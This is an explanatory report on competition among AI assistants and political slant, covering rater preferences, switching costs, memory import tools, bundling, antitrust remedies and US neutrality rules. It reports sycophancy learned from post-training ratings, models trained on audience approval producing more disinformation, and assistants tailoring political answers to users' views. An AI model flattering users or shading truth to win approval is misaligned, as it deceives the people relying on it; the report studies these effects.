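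Party still made some difference. Republicans and Democrats each thought better of answers slanted their own way than the other party and independents did, but on average both preferred unslanted answers to those. In terms of the newspaper model, people seem to want some confirmation of their views, but much less than they want a straight report.

Part of this gap may arise because the comparison sorts answers by how slanted people judged them to be, and people may be less likely to call an answer biased if they like it. The experiment with neutral instructions avoids this problem because the researchers changed the answers instead of relying on people's judgments of slant. People thought the neutral versions were better and, as Harrison reported, were more willing to trust them and to consider using the model. But interest in using the model rose only modestly, and mainly among Republicans.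 A provider that made its assistant more neutral might therefore win higher ratings but few new customers.

The neutral answers also used words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides" more often, so raters may have been responding to real balance, to balanced-sounding language, or to both. An owner could adopt the same careful tone and still leave out the most important argument, and on an unfamiliar subject most raters wouldn't know it was missing.

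### Why agreement can still win

Companies have found that people tend to rate chatbots higher for agreeing with them. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* traces sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, to the ratings that developers use in post-training. Raters rank several answers to the same prompt, and a second model learns to predict their rankings. The developer then adjusts the assistant to score well on those predictions, so the assistant learns to agree even on subjects the raters never saw.

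These raters also compare answers side by side, so the format alone can't explain why they favour agreement while Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's participants favoured neutrality. A more likely reason is that the survey asked people to look for slant in answers to a neutral question, whereas a chatbot user has often stated an opinion first. That user may enjoy an answer that supports their opinion and see it as good judgement rather than bias, even if they sincerely dislike partisan answers.

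The Center's interviews fit this explanation. Americans said they wanted information from across the political spectrum, but many interviewees also liked the chatbots' constant affirmation, and several enjoyed being told they had asked a great question. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, some participants argued with the assistant when it contradicted them and grew friendly with it when it agreed. People may want only so much agreement, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did not prefer an AI that agreed with them even more than the standard one did.

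None of these studies let people choose between assistants with known politics and then keep using the one they chose, and such direct evidence is scarce. People's preferences after months of use could differ from those in a single comparison, partly because a survey shows them both answers, while a subscriber sees only one and has to imagine what a rival would have said. People may also enjoy it a little each time an assistant agrees with them, without ever deciding that they want it to.

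Selective checking can have the same effect on people who care only about accuracy. Suppose two assistants each get 10 percent of their answers wrong, and a user agrees with 80 of the first assistant's 100 answers and 50 of the second's. Errors are equally common among the answers the user agrees with and the ones they disagree with. If the user checks half of the answers they disagree with and a tenth of the others, they will check 18 of the first assistant's answers and find about two errors, but check 30 of the second's and find three. The first assistant will seem more reliable, although the two are equally accurate.

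Users also judge assistants on qualities other than politics, and even someone who works hard to find balanced news can care more about an assistant's tone than its slant. One Indian interviewee avoided television news because of its bias and read 10 to 12 articles from both sides on subjects such as the war in Gaza. This interviewee preferred ChatGPT to Gemini, but mainly because ChatGPT's answers felt like a conversation.

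### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou simulated a developer training a model on audience approval alone. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts based on real products, candidates and news stories. GPT-4o-mini played the audience, as 20 characters who read two competing messages, gave their thoughts and picked one. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning messages and, in one version of the method, on the audience's thoughts as well.

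The table gives the results for that version. A win rate of 50 percent would mean that training had made no difference.

| Task and type of harm | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | Harmful messages before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
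| | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The share of election messages with populist rhetoric also rose, from 27 to 30 percent for Qwen and from 23 to 25 percent for Llama. Encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media rose too, but stayed below 2 percent. Across both training methods, 18 of the 20 measurements of harm went up, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

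The paper's best-known figures make the trade-off between success and honesty look more consistent than it was. The 188.6 percent rise in social media disinformation is real, but it started from 1.7 percent of messages, and Llama's disinformation on the same task fell. For the elections task, the headline figures combine Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3 percent rise in disinformation, although Llama's own rise was 26.2 percent. Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented products more often after training but won hardly any more contests, so greater dishonesty didn't always bring greater success.

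A simulated audience may be easier to fool than a real one. The characters saw each pair of messages once, never found out that a claim was false and had no chance to stop trusting whoever made it. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's reputation model, outlets slant less when readers expect to learn the truth, but El and Zou's set-up removes that check. El and Zou compared the simulation with real people only for sales, where participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56 percent). That result supports the finding that training made the pitches more appealing, but it doesn't show that voters would reward disinformation.

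The models were also writing advertisements and campaign messages, which people expect to be one-sided. El and Zou measured deception rather than left–right slant. But the mechanism carries over to assistants. If a provider trains on approval, and users approve of things they can't check, competition for users can make answers less honest even if no owner wants that.

### Whether party predicts the choice of assistant

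If users want agreement, they might sort themselves among assistants by party, as readers do among newspapers in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model. According to Brookings, new chatbots on conservative social media sites are already dividing the market. Hall has suggested that companies could offer assistants with different political views, so that no company would seem to dictate values to everyone, but he worries that people would then hear only what they already believe.

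So far, few people use assistants in a way that would make politics a reason for choosing one. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,273 American adults from the month before the midterm elections. About half used chatbots, but only 8 percent of all adults used them for election information. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that, of that 8 percent, 76 percent looked up candidates' positions, 71 percent checked claims they had come across elsewhere and 40 percent wanted suggestions about how to choose a candidate. That last group is about 3 percent of all adults.

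Broader questions produce higher numbers. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, about 56 percent of adults said they never used chatbots to learn about politics, so a large minority sometimes do. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* found in May 2026 that 15 percent of registered voters planned to get political information from chatbots. But 63 percent of Verasight's respondents were uncomfortable using one to help decide whom to vote for.

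There is little evidence on which assistants each party's supporters use. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* gives figures by age from February 2026. Overall, 44 percent of adults had used ChatGPT, 24 percent Gemini, 8 percent Grok and 6 percent Claude. Pew's *Men are more likely than women to report using Gemini* reports that 11 percent of men and 4 percent of women used Grok, while ChatGPT was equally popular with both. American men vote Republican more often than women do, so Grok's users may lean somewhat Republican even if none of them chose it for its politics.

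These audiences also overlap. The shares for all the chatbots in Pew's table add up to 116 percent of adults, although only about half of adults use any. The average user has therefore tried at least two, which would be unlikely if the market were divided into separate political camps. However, many users may have tried the second one only once.

Party differences in AI use and attitudes don't show whether Democrats and Republicans are sorting into different assistants. *The Politics of AI* found that 30.1 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026, but the gap was no longer statistically significant after controlling for education. In an Axios (2026) poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, by 44 percent to 35 percent.

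The clearest partisan split appears in a May 2026 survey of 68 campaign professionals, in which 82 percent of the Democrats used Claude, compared with 58 percent of the Republicans. For ChatGPT, the figures were 43 and 74 percent. Of the 18 people who used Grok, 14 were Republicans and one was a Democrat. The group is tiny and very partisan, and its members may use whatever their colleagues or contractors use, so the survey is weak evidence about ordinary voters.

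The pattern doesn't follow the slant of the answers. The Washington Post's test found OpenAI's model more one-sidedly left-leaning than Anthropic's, yet ChatGPT was the Republicans' favourite. The companies' reputations may explain the pattern better. Axios noted that Anthropic had infuriated the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. People who choose an assistant based on its maker's public disputes put pressure on the company's public conduct, but much less on what the assistant tells them.

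### One assistant that adapts to everyone

Two users can also get opposite answers without either switching assistants, because the same assistant may respond differently to each. All six models in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment did so when the user named a party, and the models furthest to the left by default tended to move furthest to the right for a conservative Republican. Those models had more room to move, and only six models were tested, but a model's default slant may be a poor guide to the answers that users with opposing politics get.

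*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* tested this in 7,500 conversations closer to ordinary use, with systems from six companies and scripted users who differed only in their politics. Each user revealed those politics through small talk, asked a question, pressed twice for a direct answer and finally asked the assistant to guess their ideology. All the systems went along with the user about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so they were able to adapt, and any restraint on political questions had another cause.

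On abortion, the systems followed very different policies:

- OpenAI's GPT answered everyone and agreed with everyone.
- Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone.
- Anthropic's Claude gave strongly conservative users an answer 35 percent of the time and refused nearly everyone else, but it did not shift towards the conservatives' views.
- xAI's Grok agreed with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers.

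Five of the six systems held the same position on climate change and Nazism no matter who was asking. Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics. Systems therefore seem to tailor their answers most on questions with no accepted answer, where users are also least able to notice the tailoring.

The effect may be much smaller in daily use, as it was in the Algorithms+Elections Project's study of real ChatGPT accounts. The scripted conversations show how the assistants respond when someone states their politics and then demands an opinion on abortion, which most people don't do.

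When users sort themselves, an owner with a slanted assistant loses those who disagree. An assistant that adapts by agreeing with everyone gives users no political reason to leave, but it doesn't spread the owner's views. Grok's behaviour on abortion falls between the two. It reinforced conservatives' views without giving liberals anything very offensive, so an owner who wanted to strengthen one side could do so this way and lose few users. The experiment can't show whether xAI intended this.

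Users may also get tailored answers on subjects they have kept quiet about. When a user had revealed a view only on abortion, Grok's answers on gun control also matched that user's political side. Grok 3 agreed with both liberals and conservatives on abortion, but Grok 4.3 no longer agreed with liberals. A single score for the model's average position would not have shown this change, and a conservative user would not have noticed it, because Grok still agreed with them.

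## What it takes to leave an assistant and what the owner loses

A user who notices a slant and dislikes it still has to decide whether leaving is worth the trouble. Users who would lose a lot by switching will tolerate more slant, so the owner can slant the assistant further without losing them.

### How much slant a switching cost permits

A switching cost is whatever a user loses in money, time, habit or stored data by moving to a rival. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces such costs to investments that customers make in one seller and would have to repeat with another, such as learning to use a piece of software. Applied to slant, the idea is that a user stays as long as

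harm from slant ≤ quality lead + switching cost

The quality lead is how much better the assistant is than its best rival at everything other than the slant. The harm is the total over all the time the user expects to keep using an assistant, because the user goes through the trouble of leaving only once but suffers the slant for as long as they stay.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the harm is the square of the slant and the best rival has no slant. The most slant a user will put up with is then

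√(quality lead + switching cost)

If the two assistants are equally good, a switching cost of 0.25 lets the owner slant by 0.5, and a switching cost of 1 lets the owner slant by 1. A quality lead has the same effect, so a lead of 0.25 with no switching cost also lets the owner slant by 0.5. Because the slant grows with the square root of these obstacles, even a small one is valuable to the owner. A switching cost of 0.01 leaves room for a slant of 0.1.

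An owner can slant its assistant further if the rival slants the same way, because only the difference in harm gives users a reason to switch. A user with a switching cost of 0.25 will tolerate a slant of up to 0.71 if the rival's slant is 0.5, compared with 0.5 if the rival is unslanted. The limit is also 0.71 if the rival is unslanted but the user notices only half the harm.

Real users differ in how much they would lose by leaving. If that loss is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across users, and the assistants are equal in quality, a slant of 0.1 drives away 1 percent of users and a slant of 0.5 drives away 25 percent.

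### Balanced at first, slanted later

Companies compete hard for customers they expect to lock in. Klemperer describes "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing, in which a seller attracts customers with a low price and raises it once they would find it hard to leave. An owner could similarly keep an assistant balanced while it gains users and slant it later.

In the simplest models this does customers no harm overall, as long as they see the later rip-off coming, because the early bargain exactly compensates them for it. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, compare the problem to shops that advertise only some of their prices, where customers learn the rest once they are inside and reluctant to leave. Slant resembles an unadvertised price, because users can see what a subscription costs but not how the assistant will answer political questions next year.

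Sellers that must charge everyone the same price have to compromise between exploiting old customers and attracting new ones. Those with the most customers lean towards exploiting them, which Klemperer calls the "fat-cat" effect. By the same logic, the owner of the most popular assistant has more reason to slant it than a newcomer does, and the newcomer can win first-time users with less slanted answers. But an owner whose assistant tailors its answers doesn't have to compromise, since it could slant only the answers given to people with years of stored conversations. The theory shows only that an owner would have a reason to do this.

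In most theoretical models, switching costs raise profits and make customers worse off, but Klemperer concedes that there is little convincing evidence from real markets.

### What a departing user leaves behind

An assistant is more useful when it remembers its user, and a new one starts without those memories. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that people who leave an AI they have used for years lose its tailored memory and have to teach their preferences again. It argues that leaving is also psychologically harder if they have confided in the AI about their relationships or how they cope with stress. The paper proposes these effects but does not measure them.

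Depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. A user who leaves can write new instructions in a few minutes but may have to upload the files and connect the apps again. Subscriptions are usually a smaller obstacle. A monthly subscriber can let the plan run out, though trying a rival's paid version first means paying for both.

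Businesses have more to rebuild when they switch. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists connections to other software, with their credentials and access rules, and collections of prompts and tests tuned to one model. It cites an estimate that moving more work to open models would be worth about $25 billion a year to the global AI economy, and treats customers' failure to move as a sign of how much they will pay for reliability and to avoid migrating. Some businesses do move when the savings are large enough. The startup Lindy, for example, reportedly shifted all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek.

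AI may also make it easier to leave. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), lock-in that comes only from the work of migrating will disappear once AI can do that work. Customers will still be held back by information they can't export and by other people who refuse to move. Users of a personal assistant can usually leave without persuading anyone else to follow, so for most people the lasting obstacle is the information their old assistant has about them.

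### Moving a memory to a rival

Rival providers have started to reduce that obstacle. MacRumors reported on March 2, 2026, in *Anthropic Adds Free Memory Feature and Import Tool to Lure ChatGPT Users*, that Claude's free users could now import memories from other assistants. Google added a similar tool to Gemini, and its product manager Maryam Sanglaji acknowledged in *Make the switch* that starting again with an unfamiliar assistant "can feel daunting".

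Both tools give the user a prompt to paste into the old assistant, which lists what it remembers. The user then copies the list into the new assistant. Gemini also accepts archives of past chats, up to 5 gigabytes each, although Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* warns that this can take a day. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that Meta now imports chat files too, and that most major chatbots let people download their conversations. A guide in the Taiwanese magazine BusinessNext covers moving memory and chats between Claude and ChatGPT in both directions.

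A reviewer for Tom's Guide's *Google just fixed the biggest problem with leaving ChatGPT* found importing memories into Gemini "surprisingly smooth". The results can still be patchy:

- Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may fail to absorb some memories or may drop personal details unrelated to work.
- OpenAI's summary of what ChatGPT remembers can leave out details, so a user who copies it may not get everything.
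- The writer of *How I Switched from ChatGPT to Claude Without Losing Data* found most of the saved memories outdated or irrelevant, and the accurate ones only a fraction of what ChatGPT had learned.
- As of April 2026, Gemini's tool did not work with school or employer accounts, or in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

People also can't easily choose what to move. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, built a free tool to show that they could. It flags sensitive conversations in an exported file and lets the user remove them before importing the rest. For now it requires installing the programming language Python, which will put most people off.

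Farrell and Klemperer expect companies with many customers to favour incompatible products and smaller rivals to favour compatible ones. Consistent with this, Anthropic and Google built import tools to attract people who already used ChatGPT. A provider has much less reason to help its own users leave, and the Data Transfer Initiative worries in *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) that AI companies will go back to trapping users with their own data.

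The pasted list depends on the old assistant to report everything it knows about the user. It also includes the user's politics, so someone who leaves because an assistant flattered their views may give the next one everything it needs to do the same.

### Habit, inattention and real preference

People may stay with a product because they like it, because they don't know the alternatives, or because they never think about it. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) separated these reasons in a field experiment with American users of Google and Bing in spring 2024. A browser extension recorded the searches of the 1,461 people in the final sample. The table shows what happened to Google users in three of the experimental groups.

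| What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|
| Asked people to choose a search engine and helped them set it up | 1.2% chose Bing |
| Paid people to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose | 33% of those who had switched for $10 kept Bing |
| Paid people $10 to use Bing for two days, then left them alone | 46% of those who had switched were still using Bing after two months |

Many Google users had been loyal partly because they underestimated Bing. Hardly anyone in the first group switched, even though the researchers removed the effort of switching and made people think about the choice. The second group faced the same choice after trying Bing, and a third of those who had switched stayed with it. Two-thirds of the people who decided to stay said Bing was better than they had expected.

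When Allcott and colleagues asked people in the third group why they were still using Bing, 38 percent said they wanted to, while 42 percent said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort. The researchers estimated that the difficulty of switching was negligible but that 34 percent of users were persistently inattentive. In their model, removing all these obstacles would raise Bing's market share from 11 to 24 percent, so most people would still choose Google.

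In another part of the experiment, closer to the problem of slant, the extension secretly reversed the order of the results on each page for some of the people trying Bing. They rated the results as worse, but the share using Bing fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from zero, though the true drop could be as large as 9 points. If people barely react to reversed search results, an owner is unlikely to lose many users by mildly slanting a few political answers.

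Users differ widely in how much it takes to make them switch. Paying Google users $1 to switch to Bing for two weeks raised Bing's share among them to 31 percent, but even $25 raised it only to 74 percent. An owner who slants a product will tend to lose the nearly indifferent users first and may keep the most attached ones even if the slant is severe.

An assistant is probably harder to leave than a search engine, because it stores more that the user would miss. Ignorance of rivals may be less of a barrier to switching, because many people have already tried several assistants.

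### How many assistants people use

ChatGPT has the largest audience but has lost market share. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Control Personal AI Data* noted that it had a majority of the market by most measures in mid-2025. *Gemini Import Tool*, a marketing blog that doesn't source its figures, puts ChatGPT's share at 86 percent in early 2025 and 64 percent a year later, while Gemini rose from 5.7 to 21.5 percent and Claude stayed at about 2 percent. These numbers are rough at best, but they suggest that many people will use a different assistant if they have a reason to, whether or not they drop the old one.

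*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed assistant users and found that the 170 who gave complete answers had used an average of 2.83 platforms in the previous six months. Only 17.6 percent had used just one. People this interested in AI may be unusual, but Pew's figures for American adults also implied that the typical chatbot user had tried at least two. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that app developers often use several models too, based on data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives access to many models.

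Using several assistants, or multi-homing, makes it easier to leave any one of them, because the user already has an account elsewhere and knows how good the alternative is. It can also be a sign that someone is looking to leave. Among the 45 Claude users in *Beyond Benchmarks*, those who used more assistants were less satisfied with Claude.

### Why relying on one source matters

An owner's influence depends on what else the audience uses. *Media Power* (Prat, 2018) defines a media organisation's power as its ability to make voters choose differently than they would if its reporting were unbiased. The measure starts with each source's share of voters' attention. As the World Economic Forum explains, a source's share for one voter is 1 divided by the number of sources that voter uses, or zero if the voter doesn't use it. Its overall share is the average across all voters.

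Suppose two assistants each reach 30 of 100 voters. The first assistant's users rely on nothing else, so its attention share is 30 percent. The second assistant's users each also follow two other sources, so its share is 10 percent. The first could have three times as much influence with an audience of the same size.

Prat's measure is an upper bound, since it assumes that the owner cares only about helping one party and that people believe what they are told. The second assumption matters a great deal. Columbia Business School's *Who Controls Votes* explains that a single source that reached everybody could sway 100 percent of voters if they were all naive, but none if they were all too sophisticated to change their minds. Kennedy and Prat (2019) applied the measure to surveys of news use in 36 countries and found that in every country at least one organisation had an attention share of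 8 percent or more.

An owner can also lose influence by this measure without losing revenue. When a user adds a second assistant but keeps the first, the first one's attention share halves, but its owner may earn as much as before. Using several assistants (multi-homing) can therefore protect users, as rival television stations did, without giving the owner any financial reason to slant less.

Counting assistants can overstate this protection. Someone may use one for code, another for pictures and a third for questions about politics. The simple formula gives each assistant a third of that person's attention, but the one used for politics supplies all the political answers.

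### What happened when people quit ChatGPT

Early in 2026, a campaign called QuitChatGPT urged people to leave OpenAI's assistant. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* gives OpenAI's deal with the US Department of Defense as one reason for leaving. Claude reached first place in Apple's App Store. *How I Switched from ChatGPT to Claude Without Losing Data* reports that ChatGPT uninstalls rose by 295 percent in a single day. It also cites Anthropic's figures that Claude's free users had grown by more than 60 percent since January and its paid subscriptions had more than doubled that year.

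People will evidently leave an assistant quickly over its maker's conduct, but how much OpenAI lost is much less clear. The 295 percent rise in uninstalls means nearly four times as many as usual, but the usual number may be small. If one user in a thousand deletes the app on a normal day, about four in a thousand did so on that day. Deleting the app also doesn't close the account, and some of Claude's new subscribers may have kept using ChatGPT.

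The campaign is also weak evidence about whether users would leave over slant. Like the Washington Post's subscribers, people were reacting to a public decision, and the deal with the Department of Defense did not slant ChatGPT's answers.

Grok would be a better test, because xAI visibly changed the assistant's politics in July 2025. Pew's figures can't show how many people quit, because they count everyone who has ever used Grok. A researcher would need to compare regular use of Grok and its rivals over the same weeks before and after the change, and count arrivals and departures separately. If conservatives joined as liberals left, total use could stay level even though many people had reacted to the slant.

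### Owners who can afford to lose users

The illustration with evenly spread switching costs can also show how an owner's finances affect slant. When the slant is s, a share s² of users leaves and 1 − s² stays. If influence is the slant multiplied by the share who stay, the owner's payoff is

(s + R) × (1 − s²)

R is how much the owner values the revenue from a full audience, on a scale where a slant of 1 with a full audience would be worth 1. The table gives the slant an owner would choose at three values of R.

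| How much revenue matters to the owner | Chosen slant | Users lost |
|---|---|---|
| Five times as much as influence (R = 5) | 0.10 | 1% |
| As much as influence (R = 1) | 0.33 | 11% |
| Not at all (R = 0) | 0.58 | 33% |

A wealthier owner belongs lower in the table, because a loss that would threaten a company dependent on subscriptions can be trivial next to a fortune like Bezos's. A large parent company can likewise cover the loss from its other businesses.

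Outside investors have a less predictable effect. Their money lets a provider survive without a profit, so losing subscribers doesn't immediately threaten it. But investors who expect future growth to repay them will care a lot about users leaving, and the provider may soon need more of their money. An owner can most easily keep slanting the assistant when the funding comes from someone who shares the owner's politics or doesn't expect a return.

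An owner can also keep users from leaving by subsidising a better model or more generous free access, which gives its assistant a lead in quality. In the example, a lead of 0.25 is enough for every user to accept a slant of 0.5, even those who face no obstacle to leaving. But if a provider loses so much revenue that its model falls behind, it loses the lead that made users accept its slant.

Even the owner in the last row, who doesn't care about money, stops at a slant of 0.58, because beyond that point the owner would lose more influence from users leaving than it would gain from slanting further. Making it easier to leave therefore restrains this owner too. If memory transfers and similar tools cut everyone's switching cost by three-quarters, so that it ranged from 0 to 0.25 instead of 0 to 1, the same owner would choose a slant of 0.29, half as much as before.

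## Bundling and choices made on the user's behalf

Import tools help people who have decided to try another assistant, but many people never chose the one they have. It came with their phone or messaging app, or their employer picked it.

### What a bundle changes for the owner

Bundling means supplying an assistant as part of another product. A WhatsApp user who dislikes Meta AI can open ChatGPT instead, but that takes a little effort every time, and the assistant already on the screen will tend to get the casual questions. Like anything that makes switching harder, this inconvenience gives the owner some room to slant the assistant. Switching is harder still if the bundled assistant can do something a rival can't, such as read the user's email.

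Bundling also reduces what the owner loses when people leave the assistant. Someone who gives up on Gemini will probably keep using Google Maps, just as Sinclair's viewers sat through national politics to get the weather. The owner in the earlier illustration valued revenue five times as much as influence and chose a slant of 0.10. If nine-tenths of that revenue came from the rest of the bundle, and continued whether or not people used the assistant, the same owner would choose a slant of 0.43. The assistant would then lose 19 percent of its users, which would reduce the company's revenue by only about 2 percent.

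That calculation assumes that people who object to a slanted assistant would stop using only the assistant. If they were angry enough to abandon the whole bundle, its owner would have more to lose than a company that sells only an assistant. A business with customers in both parties may therefore be especially careful to avoid slant. Gemini's habit of presenting both sides fits this explanation, though one company is not much evidence.

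### Gemini and the price of being the default

Google puts Gemini into its own products and pays other companies to put it into theirs. In August 2024 a US court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly through such deals. The remedies in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) cover generative AI as well as search. In the United States, Google may no longer:

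- make phone makers install Gemini in order to license its Play app store
- make payments or licences depend on a phone maker or carrier keeping rival AI products off its devices
- make payment for placing one app, such as Search, depend on placing another, such as Gemini
- sign placement deals that last more than a year.

Google must also let Apple and browser developers promote rival AI products while they have a default deal with Google. These restrictions apply to its deals with other companies, so they don't stop it from building Gemini into its own search engine.

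Google can still pay to be the default. The court declined to ban all payments to distributors or to require screens on which people choose a search engine, according to DLA Piper's *Federal court orders remedies in Google antitrust case* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* reports that the court acknowledged no other company could outbid Google, and that Apple soon signed a multibillion-dollar deal to build Gemini into Siri. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, testimony in the case had already revealed that Google paid Samsung "enormous sums" to install the Gemini app. An executive of the AI search company Perplexity testified that the company had struggled to get distribution deals.

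In an annual contest for the default position, providers compete to please the phone maker, not the user. Suppose the position would earn either of two providers $10 billion. An owner who would pay another $1 billion for political influence can outbid one who cares only about money. The phone maker has no reason to refuse the higher bid unless slant would drive away customers. Bidding for defaults could therefore favour the owner who most wants to slant. There is no sign that Google bids for that reason, but the court's rules would not prevent another owner from doing so.

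The remedies may still change. Google and the Justice Department have appealed, and Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that they asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026. A group of states wants the appeals court to ban payments for default search placement, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. The campaign group Economic Liberties wants the ban to cover AI products too, according to its *Gemini’s Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened*.

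### Meta AI, Copilot and Grok

Meta shut rival assistants out of WhatsApp, where people had been able to message ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller services such as Luzia. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, Ribera (2026), the European Union's competition chief, said Meta announced the ban in October 2025 and enforced it from January 15, 2026, leaving only Meta AI. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM (2025), had ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in December 2025. In March 2026 Meta offered rivals access for a fee, but EU regulators considered the fee so high that it amounted to another ban.

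On June 9, 2026, the EU ordered Meta to restore rival AI chatbots' free access to WhatsApp on the old terms. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes the order as temporary and based on what looks "at first sight" like an abuse of a dominant position. It will last until the investigation ends or, at the latest, until June 2029. Meta said it would appeal. It objected that OpenAI and other giants would get for free a service that many European businesses pay for, Chan (2026) reported in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*. In its full decision, the Commission rejected Meta's argument that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

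The order lets a European user consult a competitor of Meta AI without leaving the app, which removes most of the inconvenience that protects a bundled assistant. The user still has to know that the competitor is there and want a second answer. The order doesn't regulate what Meta AI tells people.

Microsoft builds Copilot into Windows and its office software. It raised the price of its consumer Microsoft 365 plans when it added Copilot to them. In October 2025 Australia's competition regulator sued the company, alleging that it had failed to tell existing subscribers they could keep a cheaper plan without Copilot. Someone who already pays for one assistant as part of a bundle has less reason to pay for another, even a less slanted one.

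Grok's place in X is unusual because politics is a large part of why people use X. Anyone can ask Grok a question in a public discussion, and everyone reading it sees the answer, including people who would never have chosen Grok. Users who object to Musk's politics may leave X rather than just stop using Grok. Those who remain are then less likely to complain about a slant toward his views, and they can't easily move to a rival network unless the people they follow move too.

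### When the buyer is not the user

Employers, app developers and public bodies choose models for people who may not know which one they are using. In some ways these buyers are better placed than users to discipline an owner. One person might need years of ordinary use to detect a moderate slant, but a company can put hundreds of questions to a model in an afternoon and repeat them after every update. For a company with 10,000 employees, a $20,000 test would cost $2 per employee, and a provider whose model failed could lose all 10,000 users at once.

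A buyer will run that test only if slant affects its business. A retailer choosing a model to handle delivery queries wants it to be cheap, fast and accurate, and will probably never learn how it answers questions about immigration. Slant matters more in an office assistant, because a company may choose it to summarise meetings and its staff may then ask it about an election. Only managers can cancel the contract, and they may never see those answers.

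The buyer may also want a slant of its own. Employers can often add instructions to an assistant, so an employer that opposed unions could tell it to stress the drawbacks of joining one. Competition between providers would then work against the employee, because a provider that refused such instructions could lose the contract to one that allowed them.

### Grok with somebody else's model inside

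On October 7, 2026, Musk announced that Grok Bot would use outside models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, whenever they were best for a task. Grok Bot is an agent app that Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX, launched in August. Musk didn't say which tasks would go to which model (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*).

A user who picked Grok Bot because of Musk's politics, or to avoid Anthropic, could get an answer from Claude. Apple's Siri similarly uses Gemini. Copilot has relied mainly on OpenAI's models, and Microsoft began offering Claude in parts of it in 2025. Counting brands can therefore exaggerate how much choice users have. If three assistants run on the same model, they share whatever slant it picked up in training, so asking all three is a poor way to cross-check an answer.

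A company that builds its app on a rival's model can still control the answers, because it can write the instructions, choose the sources and decide which questions go to which model. Grok's Republican picks apparently came from its searches or from hidden text, and an owner could add either to an assistant built on Claude. An owner could also send programming tasks to Claude and keep political questions for its own model.

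One limit on slanting is the risk that an owner will lose so much revenue that its model falls behind. An owner who can rent a leading model from a rival avoids much of that risk, provided that the rival keeps selling. A rival such as Anthropic could refuse, or forbid certain uses in its terms, but it would have to know what the owner's app was doing and be willing to lose the income.

### The US government's neutrality rules

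Governments are among the largest buyers of AI, and the American government has made neutrality a condition of purchase. President Trump signed the executive order behind this policy in July 2025, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned it into purchasing rules that December.

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires models to be truthful, acknowledge uncertainty, and remain neutral and nonpartisan. Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This restriction targets slant that is both deliberate and hidden, but the general neutrality requirement could also cover unintended slant.

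Agencies must put these requirements into new contracts. Where practicable, they should also add them to existing contracts before extending those contracts. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The rules also apply when an agency buys a model through a reseller or as part of other software, but OMB warns that such sellers may know less about the model than its developer does. Agencies don't have to apply the rules to national security systems or to models they get under a free open-source licence.

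The table shows what an agency asks of a vendor.

| Agencies must request | Agencies may also request |
|---|---|
| The policy on acceptable use | System prompts |
| A summary of the model, its training and its known risks | Results of bias tests, such as matched pairs of political prompts |
| Guides for users | Details of content filters and of changes made by resellers |
| A way for users to report biased answers | Changes made to comply with foreign governments' rules |

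Most of the information that would expose an owner's slant is optional under OMB's policy on government AI contracts. Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* described the policy as directing vendors to measure and disclose political bias, but each agency decides whether to ask for bias tests. An agency that asks will have evidence that ordinary users lack, and the rules don't require the agency to publish it.

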